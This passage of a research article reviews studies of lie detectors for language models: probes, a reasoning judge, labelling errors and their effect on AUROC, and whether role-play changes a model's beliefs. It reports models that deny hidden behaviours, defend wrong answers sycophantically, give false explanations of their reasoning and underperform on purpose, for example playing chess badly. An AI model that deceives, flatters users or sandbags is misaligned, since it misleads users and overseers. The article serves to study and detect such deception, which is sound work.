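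Both the kind of lie and the training changed between the two tests. To separate their effects, Cooney and colleagues gave the original Qwen 3.5 27B, without fine-tuning, the system prompt about the user's gender. The Apollo probe still had a balanced accuracy of 0.50 and an AUROC of 0.68, so it detects this kind of lie poorly even when a prompt causes it. The Did-You-Lie probe reached a balanced accuracy of 0.85 and an AUROC of 0.90 to 0.93, which suggests that it scored lower on the trained models because of the fine-tuning. Perhaps a denial that training has made automatic leaves less trace than one produced by following an instruction. The check covers one secret in one base model, so it may not explain the results on the other behaviours.

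### Why the reasoning judge did well

The reasoning judge had a balanced accuracy of 0.82 on the trained models, down from 0.97 and 0.95 on prompted lies from the two base models. The other methods declined far more. Part of the judge's success comes from how the team selected the lies. To make sure that a model believed the opposite of what it said, they kept only responses whose reasoning showed clear signs of that belief, and the judge reads the same reasoning.

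Suppose a model lies 100 times and mentions its real belief in the reasoning for 60 of those lies. If the judge catches 54 of those 60 and none of the other 40, its true positive rate is 54%. Once the filter removes the other 40, the rate rises to 90%. The filter has no such direct effect on the other detectors because they don't read the reasoning, although lies with explicit reasoning may be easier for them to detect as well.

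Some filter of this kind is hard to avoid, because proving that a model believes the opposite of what it says is already a form of lie detection. A test set can therefore contain only lies that some method has caught. Cooney and colleagues looked for further evidence of belief outside the training data. For example, when a user asked for a French translation of "I was very pleased with the trip," the model that assumed a female user chose the feminine form. The gender models acted on their assumption in 60% of such cases when built on Qwen 3.5 and in 78% when built on Qwen 3.6. This makes it more likely that the models held a real belief, but it doesn't show that they did in every response the team labelled a lie.

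### Labels can fail invariance too

Computing AUROC assumes the labels are correct, but each label is also a measurement, made by a rule, a judge or a person. The labeling is invariant if a response at a given η has the same chance of being labeled "lie" in every condition. If that chance differs between conditions, the AUROC can change even though the detector works as before.

Suppose that a share a of the responses labelled as lies are really honest, and a share b of those labelled honest are really lies. If these errors are unrelated to the detector's scores,

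observed AUROC = 0.5 + (1 − a − b)(true AUROC − 0.5).

Cooney and colleagues audited a published set of lies in which Llama 3.3 70B answers questions about dangerous subjects. Another model disagreed with the answer key for 34% of the responses labelled as lies and 13% of those labelled honest. If all of these were labelling errors, a detector with a true AUROC of 0.95 would score 0.74. The same detector would score 0.95 on a second data set with perfect labels, and a reader could mistakenly conclude that it failed on the first kind of lie.

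Labels based on a model's confessions can be less accurate for some models than for others. Cooney and colleagues asked models about four hidden behaviours the models did not have. Llama 3.3 70B falsely confessed on 17.5% to 20% of the questions, and the two Qwen base models on at most 2.5%. Using confessions as labels would therefore produce many more errors for Llama than for the Qwen models.

### Does role-play change what a model believes?

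Researchers who label an answer a lie because it contradicts the model's answer to a neutral prompt are assuming that the model's belief stayed the same when the prompt changed. Smith and colleagues tested this assumption by telling Gemini in the system prompt that it was Qwen, a different company's model. They then wrote, "You can stop roleplaying now. Can you tell me about yourself?" Gemini usually still claimed to be Qwen. When the system prompt instead said "Pretend you are Qwen", Gemini went back to identifying itself as Gemini after the same request. Smith and colleagues conclude that telling Gemini it was Qwen had probably changed its belief, in which case "I am Qwen" is a sincere mistake, not a lie.

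Their other test used MASK, a benchmark that gives models a role and a reason to mislead. In one scenario, the model plays a secret service agent, and the president asks about a security breach. Gemini 2.5 Pro answered in the style of a novel, describing the agent's posture and steady voice before assuring the president that all was well. MASK classifies this answer as dishonest, but Smith and colleagues doubt that the model was trying to deceive anyone. The model dropped nearly all such roles when told to stop role-playing.

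Models also differ in how realistic they judge these scenarios to be. When Smith and colleagues asked models whether the MASK prompts looked like ones from real use, larger and newer models mostly judged them unconvincing, while Gemma 3 27B judged them more plausible. The same false answer to the same prompt could therefore be attempted deception by one model and fiction by another. The deception label would then mean different things for different models, a problem psychometricians call differential item functioning, and this alone could explain a lower AUROC on the larger model.

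Even without role-play, a labelling rule can miss lies. In another MASK scenario, a church's assistant admits that the staff know about rodents in the building, but invents a pest control company and claims that the rodents stay away from the sanctuary. The benchmark labels the response honest because its rule covers only whether the staff know about the rodents. A language model given the whole transcript classified the response as deceptive.

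### New kinds of lying

Label quality matters most when researchers ask whether a detector generalizes from one kind of lie to another. In *Fine-Tuned Lie Detectors Failed to Generalize*, Hopkins, Khullar and colleagues (2026) collected about 200,000 labelled responses from eight model families in 12 settings. The models contradicted facts they had stated earlier, denied abilities they had, agreed with users' mistakes, or gave false explanations of their own answers.

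The first labels came from simple signals, such as whether an answer changed after the user expressed an opinion. The team then gave each case to GPT-5 with full information about how it arose, and about 25% of the labels changed. For self-sycophancy, where a model defends its own earlier output despite contrary evidence, 46% changed. An unsure model may switch answers at random, so a changed answer isn't always sycophantic.

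With the new labels, the team fine-tuned Gemma 3 models to answer whether they had lied. The AUROC rose from 0.60 to 0.95 on the kinds of lie used in training, but was only 0.70 to 0.75 on new kinds, barely better than asking a model that had not been fine-tuned. Detectors transferred between kinds of lie that were superficially similar. One trained on models that denied being able to read ASCII art also worked when models played chess badly on purpose, since both involve a claimed inability. Detectors trained on factual lies did not work on role-play.

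Random labelling errors can't explain this gap if they are about equally common in all the lie types. No detector can predict random errors, so they would also have limited the AUROC on the trained types. By the formula above, an observed AUROC of 0.95 is possible only if a + b is at most 0.1.

Systematic errors are different because a detector can learn them. If the rule for one setting labels every switch to a persona as a lie, a detector can score well there by recognizing personas but fail where the lies have another form. Hopkins and colleagues consider this a possible cause and offer two others: some responses may be reflexes instead of attempts to mislead, and a model may be unable to report the reasons for its answer truthfully because it has no access to them.

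An audit against human judgement could show whether the labels are equally good for each kind of lie. In Hopkins and colleagues' audit, GPT-5 agreed with a human annotator on all 10 examples of sycophancy, 7 of 10 false explanations and 6 of 10 responses from games. With so few examples, the true agreement rate for games could be anywhere from about 26% to 88%. Around 100 examples of each kind of lie would reduce the uncertainty to about 10 percentage points either way.
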